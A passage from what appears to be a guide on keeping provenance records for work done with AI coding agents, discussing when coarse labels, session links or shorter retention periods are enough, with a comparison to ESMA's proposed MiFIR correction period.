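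### Where a coarser record is enough

The formatter in E7 needs one entry with its name, version and time. The 20 lines it changed don't need separate labels, as long as the record keeps the code from before and after.

When one person works with one agent and all the output is code that tests can check, the session may need only a label and a link to the log. The Linux kernel records less than that, since its reviewers judge the patch itself. Throwaway scripts and abandoned experiments need no labels unless someone later copies part of them into real work.

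Old records can also hold less detail. ESMA plans to shorten the default period for correcting past errors in MiFIR reports from five years to three, because older data is usually of limited use to supervisors. Firms must still keep their own records for five years. Mara's team could similarly delete the text of old sessions after a year or two and keep the labels, as suggested earlier for private material.

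Deciding in advance which entries deserve a full record is riskier, as E3 showed. The harness can record every entry with little overhead, so it is better to save people's time. A team could ask Mara to check inputs only for the three or four claims that reach the final report, including the date.
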